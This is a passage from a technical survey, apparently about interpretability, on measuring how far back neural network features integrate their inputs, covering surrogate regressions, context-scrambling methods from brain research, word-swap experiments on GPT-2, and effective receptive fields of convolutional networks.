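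One can instead regress the value before the ReLU, which is easy to record in a network. This needs only one kernel, but the fit depends mostly on positions far below the threshold, where errors don't matter. In a TopK SAE, that value alone doesn't determine whether the latent is active, because only the k latents with the largest values are kept.

### What a history term means in a network

In a recurrent layer, the history term can describe a real cause, as it does for the earlier feature $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$. A linear regression of $h_t$ on $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ recovers both weights exactly, and if we set $h_{t-1}$ to zero, $h_t$ drops by 0.9 times the original value of $h_{t-1}$.

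But the input kernel from that regression has a weight only at lag 0, which would suggest an integration window of one token. The older inputs now act through the history term. For a linear feature, the total effect of an input at lag $\tau$ is

$$K_\tau = k_\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{\tau} g_j\, K_{\tau - j},$$

which gives 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The temporal receptive field is $K$, and reading it off $k$ alone would be a serious mistake. In a layer with many units, one unit's past can also stand in for the past of others, so its history weight may be only partly causal.

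A transformer is different. During one pass, a feature in layer 10 at position $t-1$ can influence later positions only in the layers above. The same feature at position $t$ is a function of the layers below, so no path connects the two. Any history weight is a statistical stand-in for inputs that the regression omits or describes badly. For the French feature, a linear regression on the previous activation alone gives a weight of about 0.89. If we add a term for whether the current word is French, the weight falls to zero. (SAEs that give each latent a decay term are an exception, because their encoders do use the past value.)

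When the model generates the text, a feature's earlier activations can cause later ones. An active French feature may make the model more likely to produce another French word, which becomes the next input and activates the feature again. This influence passes through the token, so a regression that fully describes the tokens would still give the history term no weight. To separate the two cases, one can suppress the feature at position $t-1$ and run the model twice, once with the original text held fixed and once with a newly generated continuation. The feature's later activations in the same layer can change only in the second run.

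### False coupling

Coupling kernels are even easier to misread. Pillow and colleagues caution that theirs need not reflect connections between cells, since shared input noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose two features are

$$A_t = u_t + a_t, \qquad B_t = u_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $u$, $a$ and $b$ are independent series, each with variance 1 and no correlation over time. A regression of $B_t$ on $A_{t-1}$ gives a weight of ½, although changing $A$ would do nothing to $B$. Adding $u_{t-1}$ to the regression reduces the weight to zero.

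Two features in the same transformer layer cannot affect each other during a single pass, so any coupling weight between them is spurious. A weight from a lower layer to a higher one may be causal, and researchers can test this by switching off the lower feature. They also have an advantage over physiologists because they have the complete input. A shared input is unobserved only if the regression omits it. For example, a regression with 100 lags would omit a title 500 tokens back.

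Coupling terms can also distort the input kernel. In the retina, part of the suppressive region around each cell's receptive field disappeared from the input kernel when the model included neighbouring cells. In a network, the regression could likewise assign weight that belongs to the inputs to other features that respond to the same tokens. A regression meant to measure a receptive field should therefore usually omit coupling terms.

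### Random deletions and sparse regression

This leaves a regression of the activation on the inputs, and the experimenter can also choose those inputs. Machine-learning researchers call the result a surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to the responses of a complicated one.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find which sentences of a document led a language model to a particular statement. It deletes each sentence with probability ½, records the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the original statement, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a LASSO linear regression to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with one weight per sentence. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.

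In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 deletion patterns to estimate the weights of a document's 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the LASSO can if few sentences matter, as was typical in the documents examined. The evaluation covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 patterns, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, semantic similarity and the deletion of one sentence at a time. Attention scores came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

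To apply the method to a feature, one replaces the probability with the feature's activation at a fixed token. Deleting a 20-token sentence then moves everything before it 20 positions closer to that token, so the lags change along with the content. This matters more for receptive fields than for citations, and replacing the sentence with unrelated text of the same length avoids it.

The weights also depend on how much text is deleted. Suppose two sentences mention the same person, and a feature is active if at least one of them is present. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score of zero. If we delete each with probability ½, the feature is always active when the first sentence is present and active half of the time when it is absent, so the regression gives each sentence a weight of ½. With a deletion probability of 10%, the weight falls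 to 0.1.

None of these answers is wrong, but they answer different questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes the distribution of questions in what defines an explanation, along with the allowed surrogates and the measure of error. It also examines whether the questions can distinguish one surrogate from another. If we always delete "New York" as a unit, for example, no amount of data can separate the effect of "New" from that of "York".

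### Adding an output curve

Genomics researchers have fitted surrogates with the full structure of an LN model. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues introduced one such method, SQUID, in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (2024). SQUID takes a DNA sequence, makes 100,000 variants by mutating each position with a probability of 10%, and runs them through the network. It then fits a weighted sum over positions and nucleotides, followed by a flexible curve made of sigmoids. A third component, the noise model, describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around the curve. Because the network is deterministic, this scatter is the surrogate's own error.

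For one representative sequence, adding a curve to a linear surrogate raised its $R^2$ on test variants from 0.584 to 0.862. The sequence contained a seven-letter protein binding site, and almost any two mutations in the site reduced the network's output to near its background level. Further mutations had little additional effect, and a linear model cannot express this saturation. When pairwise terms were added without a curve, they absorbed the saturation and wrongly appeared as interactions of similar strength between every pair of positions.

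Seitz and colleagues also found that SQUID predicted the measured effects of mutations at 15 disease-related sites better than the networks did. With Enformer, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.450 to 0.480. They suggest that the surrogate smooths out fluctuations in the network that have no biological meaning. That is useful for biology, but those fluctuations are part of what the network computes, so accuracy on the network's held-out responses is the more relevant score for a description of the network.

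In *PoolParty*, Liu, Cordero and Kinney (2026) varied position directly to study SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and rejoin RNA. They inserted 2,000 possible cutting sites of varying strength at 100 positions around an existing site and measured how the network's prediction for the existing site changed. Each insertion had a control in which a single mutation disabled the new site, so the difference between the two separated the site's effect from that of the added sequence.

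They grouped the results into a grid of 100 positions by 100 strengths and fitted smooth curves for position, strength and their interaction. Held-out $R^2$ was 0.82 on one side of the existing site and 0.71 on the other, and suppression was strongest about 20 letters away. Each cell of the grid was an average over 20 inserted sequences, so the scores do not measure how well the curves predict the effect of an individual sequence. The equivalent for a language model would be to insert a phrase at many distances before a token and plot its effect on a latent.

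### When a local fit fails to generalise

ContextCite assigns weights to the sentences of one document. Such weights may not carry over to other text, even if we group them by lag. For the York feature, a regression on random replacements gives "New" a negative weight in "New York" but a weight of zero in "New shoes", where the feature stays inactive. Each fit is accurate for its own passage, so measuring accuracy on new deletions from the same passage, as Kang and colleagues do to score SPEX, cannot reveal this problem.

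SQUID's global design offers a partial remedy by inserting mutated copies of a binding site into random DNA sequences instead of varying one natural sequence. The resulting weights describe the site's average effect across these backgrounds. For a language model, one could insert a phrase into many unrelated natural passages, since random tokens would be a poor background.

Altered text may also be unlike the text the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it both predicts the effects of the interventions and comes from a model whose training covered inputs altered in that way. Most language models have not been trained on text with random gaps or mask tokens, so a surrogate can accurately predict their responses to such text and still describe behaviour that ordinary text never produces. Substituting fluent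 text reduces this risk but still leaves abrupt changes of subject.

The weights also do not transfer reliably between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from yes-or-no reading questions and compared the effects across language models. The median agreement on these effects was 0.451, lower than the agreement between the models' predictions. Two closely related versions of Llama reached 0.826. The models largely agreed on how much a deletion changed their internal vectors ($r^2 = 0.86$), but much less on how far the change pointed towards one answer or the other ($r^2 = 0.20$).

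Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a surrogate, AT2, that does carry over to new passages of text within one model. Instead of a weight for each sentence, it learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell m}$ for each attention head $m$ in layer $\ell$. The score of sentence $i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, m} \theta_{\ell m}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell m}(i),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell m}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to the sentence, averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficients come from random deletions across a training set. After that, scoring a new passage requires no further deletions, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every example.

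For a latent, one would train the coefficients to predict changes in its activation, using only heads earlier in the network. Unlike a kernel with a fixed weight for each lag, such a surrogate could weight the same lag differently in each passage. It would still add up separate contributions from each sentence, so the feature that needs only one of two sentences would still be hard to model.

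## Measuring integration windows by changing the context

Regressions and triggered averages estimate a weight for each input, which requires a lot of data and an assumption about how the feature combines its inputs. Measuring only how far back the inputs matter is easier. One keeps a stretch of input fixed, changes the input around it and checks whether the feature's activation changes.

### Scrambled stories

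Brain researchers first measured integration windows this way with films. Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, scanned people watching silent films that ran forward, backward or in shuffled pieces. Early visual areas responded reliably in every case, but several higher areas did so only when the film ran forward. The researchers estimated that some of these higher areas depended on about the last 12 seconds of film and others on about the last 36.

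*Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (Lerner, Honey and colleagues, 2011) shuffled the words (0.7 seconds long on average), sentences (7.7 seconds) or paragraphs (38 seconds) of a seven-minute spoken story, then correlated each listener's brain response with the average response of the other listeners. Early auditory cortex responded consistently to every version, even the recording played backwards. Areas further along the pathway needed intact words or sentences, and some parietal and frontal areas needed intact paragraphs. The medial prefrontal cortex responded consistently only to the whole story.

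This measure does not work for artificial networks. All the listeners heard the same shuffled story, so a low correlation means that an area's response became erratic. A network gives identical activations every time it processes the same text, however incoherent the text is. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a simulated version that used 100 different shuffles of one story. The simulation predicted brain responses from the features of a recurrent language model and measured the reliability of these predictions within each subject.

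Another of Lerner and colleagues' analyses can be applied directly to neural networks. They cut up the brain's response to a shuffled story, put the pieces back in the original order and correlated the result with the response to the intact story. In one area of the superior temporal gyrus, the rearranged responses to shuffled sentences matched the intact response. At the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, only the rearranged responses to shuffled paragraphs matched it. Sarkar and Howard rearranged activations in the same way to measure the integration windows of network layers.

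### The same segment in two contexts

Shuffling at three sizes gives only a coarse estimate. Temporal context invariance (TCI), also from brain research, uses many more sizes. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) applied it to artificial networks in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*. They cut 6,184 segments of recorded speech at each of 23 durations, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds. For each duration, they joined the segments in two random orders and ran both recordings through the network, so that each segment occurred twice with different neighbours.

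Let $r_A(s,t)$ be a unit's activation at time $t$ after the start of segment $s$ in the first recording, and $r_B(s,t)$ its activation at the same point in the second. The cross-context correlation is

$$\rho(t) = \mathrm{corr}_s\big(r_A(s,t),\, r_B(s,t)\big),$$

where the correlation runs over all segments. If the unit's integration window fits inside the segment, at some moment the unit depends on the segment alone, and the correlation reaches 1. If the window is longer, part of the context always affects the activation and the peak stays lower. Keshishian and colleagues define the window as the segment duration at which the peak reaches 0.75, interpolating between the durations they tested.

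For a linear feature with independent inputs of equal variance, we can calculate the correlation. The activation is a sum of two parts, one from the segment and one from the context. The first is the same in both recordings and the second is independent between them, so the correlation is the segment's share of the variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in S} k_\tau^2}{\sum_{\tau} k_\tau^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of lags that fall inside the segment. For a feature whose weights decay as $0.9^\tau$, a segment of $n$ steps gives at most $1 - 0.81^n$, which reaches 0.75 at $n = 6.6$. Yet inputs much further back still contribute, and a threshold of 0.95 would give a window of 14.2 steps. The length of a window therefore means little without its threshold, although comparisons between units depend on it less.

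TCI can also detect features that both the STA and STC miss. For example, the parity feature is active when the product of the inputs at lags 1, 2 and 3 is $+1$. If a segment covers only two of these inputs, the third is random and the correlation is 0. If the segment covers all three, the correlation is 1. TCI therefore gives a window of three steps, or 2.75 with interpolation.

Keshishian and colleagues studied DeepSpeech2, a network that transcribes speech. It has two convolutional layers followed by five long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which are recurrent layers with learned gates that control what the state keeps. The LSTM layers process the recording in both directions, so their windows cover both earlier and later sound. The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 milliseconds in the last LSTM layer, roughly from the length of a phoneme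 to that of a word.

In an untrained copy of the network, the median windows of the five LSTM layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the windows in the first four layers of the network and lengthened them in the later ones, so the hierarchy does not come from stacking layers alone. For 98.9% of units, the peak correlation eventually levelled off above 0.9, so almost every unit had a limited window. Windows grew similarly with depth in a purely recurrent network and a purely convolutional one.

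Another method computes the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each input would change the activation. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) did this for HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, three transformers trained on speech without transcripts. The higher layers of HuBERT had an effective context close to that of a model trained to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech, and much smaller than that of a model trained to recognise words. Gradients take little compute, but they describe only small changes. In the earlier example, the feature for the English York is exactly at the ReLU's threshold when "New" precedes "York". If its bias were slightly negative, its gradient would be zero, even though replacing "New" would activate it.

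### Swapping one word or the whole past

With text, one can change a single word and follow the effect forwards. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, did this with 600-word passages from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. A separate language model proposed the five most probable alternatives to each word, and they sampled the replacement from those. If $h_i(t)$ is a unit's activation at position $t$ of passage $i$, and $h_i^{(k)}(t)$ is its activation after a swap at position $k$, the window is

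$$\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{IK} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\, h_i(k+\tau) - h_i^{(k)}(k+\tau) \,\big|,$$

where $I$ is the number of passages and $K$ the number of swaps in each. Dividing by $\theta(0)$, which was always the largest value in their data, puts all units on the same scale. The result is a curve over lags, whereas TCI gives a single duration.

For every layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the best fit was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

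$$\frac{\theta(\tau)}{\theta(0)} \approx c\,(\tau + 1)^{-a} + (1 - c)\, e^{-b\tau}.$$

The median power-law share $c$ rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. The power-law and exponential parts both decayed more slowly in later layers. The median exponent $a$ fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, and the exponential rate $b$ fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6. In LLaMA, a much larger model, the power-law share also rose with depth, but the decay rates changed little.

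The power law matters more than the small values of $c$ suggest because its tail is long. With $c = 0.25$ and $a = 0.512$, the power law alone gives a word 100 positions back about 2.4% of the effect of the current word. An exponential with $b = 0.697$ falls below 0.1% within ten positions. Summed over all lags, the power law contributed 20 times as much as the exponential in GPT-2's final layer.

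When a window follows a power law with an exponent below 1, any single number for its length also depends on how much text the experiment included. For $a = 0.512$, half of the power law's total over 600 positions lies within about 155 positions of the feature. If the same curve continued for 6,000 positions, the halfway point would move to about 1,480.

An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows apart from a peak at lag 0, which Skrill and Norman-Haignere attribute to the residual stream. The greater influence of nearby words therefore comes from training on text, not from attention alone.

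Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, replaced all the preceding context rather than a single word. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with a comma and the word "and" in the middle. A recurrent language model processed the second half of each sentence after its real first half, and again after each of 30 random substitutes from elsewhere in the novel. For each unit, they measured the absolute difference in activation between the real and substitute contexts at each word of the shared second half, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to these differences. The unit's timescale is the number of words until the difference halves.

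About 70% of the 635 units analysed in the top layer had timescales under three words, and only 13% had timescales over seven. A unit already known to track sentence structure had a timescale of about seven words, while two units that track whether a subject is singular or plural had timescales of about three. The distribution was similar in a model that processes text one character at a time, where over 63% of units had timescales under three characters and one had a timescale of 50. Timescales were stable across texts, with a correlation of 0.82 between those measured on the novel and those measured on Wikipedia.

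They also shuffled the words of the original first half instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales in both conditions, so these units mainly retained which words had occurred. A few units, nearly all with long timescales, had longer timescales when the words were replaced than when they were shuffled, which suggests that these units need coherent text to maintain a memory of it.

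TCI, context replacement and word swaps agree for some features but not others, as the following calculations show for inputs of $+1$ or $-1$.

| Feature | TCI, correlation of 0.75 | Context replacement, difference halved | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights decay as $0.9^\tau$ | 6.6 steps | 6.6 steps | Effect halves by lag 6.6 |
| Copies the input 20 steps back | 1 step | 20 steps | Effect only at lag 20 |
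| Parity of lags 1 to 3 | 3 steps | 3 steps | Equal effects at lags 1 to 3 |

The disagreement is largest in the second row. TCI uses the peak correlation at any time, including after the segment has ended, so it measures how wide the range of lags is, not how far it is from the present. The time of the peak gives that distance. Dividing by $\theta(0)$ would fail in the second and third rows because a swap at lag 0 has no effect there.

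The measurements also disagree when inputs are redundant. The earlier feature needs only one of the two sentences that mention a person, so swapping the name in either sentence doesn't change its activation, but replacing the entire past switches it off. Single-word swaps can therefore make a window seem much shorter than it is.

### Windows that follow position and windows that follow structure

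An average window of ten words could mean that a feature always depends on the last ten words, or that it depends on everything since the start of the sentence. The first kind of window is position-yoked (time-yoked if the input is sound) and the second is structure-yoked. Slowing down a speech recording can distinguish the two. A time-yoked window keeps its length in milliseconds, while a structure-yoked one stretches with the words.

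Keshishian and colleagues slowed speech down by 20% and computed an adaptation index for each unit:

$$\frac{I_{\mathrm{mod}} / I_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1}{D_{\mathrm{mod}} / D_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1}.$$

Here $I_{\mathrm{mod}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the integration windows for modified and normal speech, and $D_{\mathrm{mod}}/D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the factor by which the speech's duration changes, in this case 1.2. An index of 0 means the window stays fixed, and 1 means it stretches as much as the speech does. If a 400-millisecond window grows to 467 milliseconds, the index is 0.84.

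In DeepSpeech2, the median index for slowed speech rose from 0.19 in the first LSTM layer to 0.84 in the third. For sped-up speech, it rose from 0.21 to 0.63. The smaller increase for fast speech may reflect the network's difficulty with it, since it got 10.4% of words wrong, compared with 8.3% for slow speech and 7.6% at normal speed. In the untrained network, the index stayed near 0. The purely convolutional network also adapted more in later layers, but less than the two networks with recurrent layers. The indices may be too low because the speech was stretched uniformly, and people don't lengthen every sound equally when they slow down.

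Lerner and colleagues predicted in 2011 that windows in the brain would follow the amount of information, not absolute time. More recent work on auditory cortex contradicts this, at least for short windows. Sabat and colleagues stretched and compressed sounds by a factor of two, and the windows of neurons in ferret auditory cortex did not change. They focused on a higher auditory region, where they thought adaptation was most likely. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute reports that a study led by Norman-Haignere found the same in human auditory cortex with slowed speech. Unlike the later layers of the speech recogniser, auditory cortex therefore seems not to adjust its windows to the rate of speech.

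These results don't settle how brain areas that integrate over sentences or paragraphs update their context. They could do so continuously, word by word, or mainly when one event ends and another begins. *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales* compares these accounts. It notes that an earlier study by Chien and Honey favoured continuous updating, based on how quickly listeners' brain responses converged after different beginnings.

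Text can't be slowed down, so Skrill and Norman-Haignere looked for changes at sentence boundaries. They joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed all punctuation and capital letters. They then measured the average effect of a swap at position $k$ on the activation at position $j$, written $\Theta[j,k]$. Their boundary metric uses differences of the form

$$\Theta[j,k] - \Theta[j-1,k-1],$$

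where $k$ is the first word of a sentence. Both terms have the same lag, but in the second the swapped word belongs to the previous sentence. A position-yoked window gives a difference of zero. A positive difference means that a word loses influence when a boundary separates it from the feature.

The median metric in GPT-2 rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12, and stayed near 0 in the untrained model. The published formula for $\Theta$ does not divide by the size of the response, so larger activations in later layers might account for part of the rise. But larger activations would not explain why the full matrix shows a separate triangle of strong effects for each sentence in the later layers. The effect also appeared with sentences of 8 and 36 words, with noun phrases, and in LLaMA. It was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, probably because their consecutive sentences have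 related content.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested paragraph boundaries with texts written by ChatGPT, each containing three paragraphs of three 12-word sentences. Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries. This is weak evidence against a hierarchy of windows, because the topic did not always change clearly between paragraphs, and 36-word paragraphs may be too short for a model to treat as separate units.

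Punctuation matters much more in other experiments. When Chien and colleagues split the text at a full stop instead of a comma and "and", most units in their recurrent model had timescales near zero. The model nearly reset at the end of a sentence. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, reached a similar conclusion for transformers by measuring next-word predictions. They kept the last $w$ words of a 100-word passage and removed the earlier ones, shuffled them or replaced them with random words. Their measure, the local-prediction deficit, is

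$$\mathrm{Deficit}(w, d) = \mathrm{JS}(N_{w,d},\, M_{w,d}),$$

where $N$ is the model's prediction from the full passage, $M$ is its prediction from the altered one, and $d$ is the distance from the start of the sentence to the word being predicted. JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the full passage gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the local window gives it 0.5, with one alternative word taking the rest, the deficit is about 0.15.

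Liu and Ding varied $w$ and $d$ from 1 to 20 words, with 1,000 articles for each value of $d$, in English and Chinese. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the deficit fell roughly as a power law as the window grew, with an extra drop when the window reached the start of the sentence. The extra drop was similar in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and in 1,000-word passages, but was absent in an untrained GPT-2. It was weaker in 100 people who continued Chinese articles. Their deficit had already fallen sharply one word before the boundary, perhaps because they could infer where the sentence began.

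Deleting the last punctuation mark almost eliminated the boundary effect in the models. Replacing nouns and verbs with random ones weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Chinese, a comma followed by a conjunction also acted as a boundary for both models. In English, this combination had a weak effect in Qwen2.5 and none in GPT-2.

This seems to conflict with the word-swap results, which show a boundary effect without any punctuation, but the experiments differ. Skrill and Norman-Haignere mostly used unrelated sentences, so an abrupt change of subject could have marked the boundary. They also measured internal units, and a small change inside a model may not noticeably alter its predictions. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own texts, so the role of punctuation in the windows of individual features is still unclear. In ordinary text, which has punctuation, boundary effects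 could well be larger than one would expect from the 0.074.

### What an average window hides

Absolute differences discard the direction of an effect, so they can't separate a feature for New York from a feature for York in England. Removing the absolute value wouldn't help, because a swap that raises the activation in one passage is offset by the opposite swap, which lowers it in another. Separating the two features would require sorting the signed changes by the words involved, which takes far more data and amounts to estimating a temporal receptive field.

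The choice of replacement also affects the result. A word's most probable substitutes often have similar meanings, so they may preserve what the feature responds to. If a feature tracks legal vocabulary, replacing "court" with "tribunal" changes its response much less than replacing "court" with "kitchen". Implausible replacements have a different drawback, because the experiment then partly measures how the model processes nonsense. Skrill and Norman-Haignere obtained similar boundary results with probable and unrestricted words, but they tested typical units, not features selective for one topic. Liu and Ding's boundary effect was consistently stronger when they filled the distant context with shuffled or random words than when they deleted it.

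Averaging over passages can change the shape of a window as well. Suppose that a unit's window is exponential in every passage, but the rate $b$ varies between passages with density $e^{-b}$. The average is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-b\tau}\, e^{-b}\, db = \frac{1}{\tau + 1},$$

which is exactly a power law with $a = 1$. The power laws in GPT-2 could therefore come from units whose windows are exponential in each passage but vary in length. A structure-yoked feature can be just as misleading. If a feature depends equally on every word since the start of a 12-word sentence, its average window declines in a straight line and reaches half its height at lag 6. In no individual sentence does the effect decline at all.

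Averages over units hide differences between the units. The median timescale of Chien and colleagues' units is under three words, but 13% of the units have timescales above seven words. When they disabled one group of long-timescale units, the model became worse mainly at predicting the last words of sentences. Skrill and Norman-Haignere fit each unit separately but did not examine how units within a layer differ in their response to structure.

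Sparse features, such as SAE latents, require a different design. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, fewer than one of TCI's 6,184 segments would activate it on average at any given moment after the start, so there would often be no variation to correlate. With random word swaps, nearly all differences would be zero, and collecting 100 active positions at each lag would take about a million swaps.

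It is more efficient to start from positions where the latent is active and change the context before them. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) does something similar for predictions. It defines the minimal context length as the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, with the top token's probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. For a latent, one could keep the last $w$ tokens, replace everything earlier with unrelated text, and find the smallest $w$ that restores 90% of the activation. Testing powers of two from 1 to 1,024 tokens, with 20 substitute contexts for each length, takes 220 runs per activation. This gives each activation its own window, so it would reveal whether a latent depends on two tokens in one passage and 300 in another.

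This design includes only passages in which the latent is already active, so it would never show that "New" keeps the York feature inactive. To find inputs that suppress a latent, one would also have to change the context at positions where the latent is inactive but the current token often activates it.

### Recent models and SAE latents

Newer studies found evidence of long integration windows in current language models, but they mostly measured whole models instead of single features. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), restricting every layer of a trained transformer to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.36 nats per token, which lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 30%. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) removed one earlier sentence at a time. About 90% of nearby sentences contributed to the prediction,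 and 55–60% still did beyond 500 tokens, with no sharp cutoff.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) comes closer to context replacement by placing different prompts before the same continuation. The prompt's effect on the model's internal state faded at a rate comparable to that of a one-word change. If this held for individual features too, word swaps and context replacement would often give similar decay rates in transformers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that the word-to-word change in Qwen3-4B's internal state is largest immediately after a sentence boundary. This is consistent with structure-yoked windows but does not measure them, because the first word of the new sentence could cause the change by itself.

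No one seems to have published integration windows for SAE latents in any model. Luo and colleagues measured persistence, which is a different property. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) provides the closest evidence. In layer 8 of one set of SAEs, a single token was enough to activate 76% of the latents, and the other 24% needed more context.

The 76% can include latents with windows longer than one token, so it doesn't show that most latents have one-token windows. It would include the York feature, for example, which "York" alone activates but a preceding "New" switches off. The 24% doesn't show how far back the remaining latents depend on the text, which could be two tokens or two thousand. Applying the 220-run procedure to a random sample of latents would measure that distance.

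## Convolutional and recurrent networks, from fixed filters to gated memory

By changing the context, we can find how far back a feature's inputs reach without knowing the network's weights. In convolutional and recurrent networks, we can also calculate part of the answer directly from the weights. A linear convolution or linear recurrence has a single kernel, which we can calculate exactly. Nonlinear layers and gates make the kernel vary with the input, and the idea of a time constant does not even apply to a feature that works like a switch.

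### The nominal window of a convolution

Each convolutional layer with $k$ weights and dilation $d$ extends the window by $(k-1)d$ steps, so a unit at the top of a stack has a window of at most

$$W = 1 + \sum_{\ell} (k_\ell - 1)\, d_\ell$$

steps, where the 1 counts the current input. With $k = 2$ and dilations that double from 1 to 512, ten layers give $1 + 1{,}023 = 1{,}024$ steps. Without dilation, the same window would take 1,023 layers. This maximum is the nominal receptive field.

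In the ten-layer network, only one path connects each input to the top unit, because each lag from 0 to 1,023 can be written as a sum of distinct powers of two in only one way. Suppose the network is linear and every layer puts a weight of $a$ on the current value and $b$ on the older one. The kernel's weight at a given lag is then $a^{10-m}\, b^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of powers of two in the sum. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the weight is 0.002 at lag 511, which is the sum of nine powers of two, and 0.5 at lag 512, which is itself a power of two. Influence therefore doesn't have to fall smoothly with distance, and the wide bumps that make long GLM kernels possible to estimate would blur a kernel like this one.

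### Why the effective field is smaller

Without dilation, many paths lead to the middle of the window and very few to its ends. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this to explain why units in image networks depend mostly on a small part of their nominal field. They call the inputs with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field. For $n$ layers of $k$ equal weights, the influence is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of

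$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}.$$

The effective field therefore grows with the square root of the depth, while the nominal field grows in proportion to it.

For example, 20 layers with $k = 3$ have a nominal window of 41 steps, but the standard deviation is only 3.65 steps, and about 95% of the weight falls on the central 15. These would be the central pixels in an image, but in a causal sequence model the middle of the window lies in the past, so the weight peaks at lag 20 and the current input gets only $1/3^{20}$ of it, or about one part in 3.5 billion.

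Real networks avoid this extreme because their weights are unequal and most have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Skip connections create extra paths for recent inputs. In the ten-layer dilated network with $a = b = 1$, they raise the weight of the current input from 1 to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and leave the weight at lag 1,023 at 1. The general analysis in the image study also found that skip connections shrank the effective field, while dilation enlarged it.

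Training also changes the effective field. In a network that labels street scenes, it grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across during training, still less than a third of the nominal width of 505 pixels. In the context-swap measurements on DeepSpeech2, training lengthened the windows only in the later layers.

### What gradients measure and what they miss

Luo and colleagues computed these fields from gradients. They set the gradient to 1 at the chosen output unit and 0 at all others, then ran the backpropagation step normally used in training. One backward pass gives $\partial h_t / \partial x_{t-\tau}$ for every lag $\tau$. This derivative is the kernel's weight in a linear network, but it depends on the input in a nonlinear one, so they averaged over random inputs.

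For Gaussian white noise, the average derivative is proportional to the STA, so it also misses features such as $x_{t-1}^2$, whose positive and negative slopes cancel. Averaging the absolute value of the derivative prevents this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

Saturation is harder to fix. Suppose a feature is $\sigma(10x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the input $x$ is 1. The derivative is about 0.0005, so a receptive field based on gradients would leave this input out, even though changing $x$ from 1 to 0 halves the activation. Gates in recurrent networks often saturate, so the inputs that hold a gate open can have almost no gradient.

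Even a convolutional network with fixed weights can have an effective receptive field that depends on the input's content. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examined a network that smooths images while keeping their edges. The effective field was always small for points on strong edges, but for points in flat regions it grew with the amount of smoothing and stayed mostly inside the boundary of the surrounding object. An average over positions would therefore not describe the field at either kind of point.

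In *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the method to spiking networks, whose units accumulate input over time and send all-or-nothing pulses. Their field has an entry $\partial y[t]/\partial x[t-\tau]$ for every location and lag. Summing the final time step's entries over all locations gives a temporal field. They applied the method to spiking transformers for images, using 60 random inputs per experiment. One had a markedly narrower spatial field than an ordinary vision transformer, which they attribute to its extra convolutional layers.

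These comparisons average over time steps, so they reveal little about lags. The temporal field also sums signed derivatives, so a location that excites the unit can cancel one that suppresses it. A pulse is all or nothing, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Any useful gradient has to come from a smooth substitute for the pulse, and the choice of substitute affects the field.

### Exact kernels of linear recurrences

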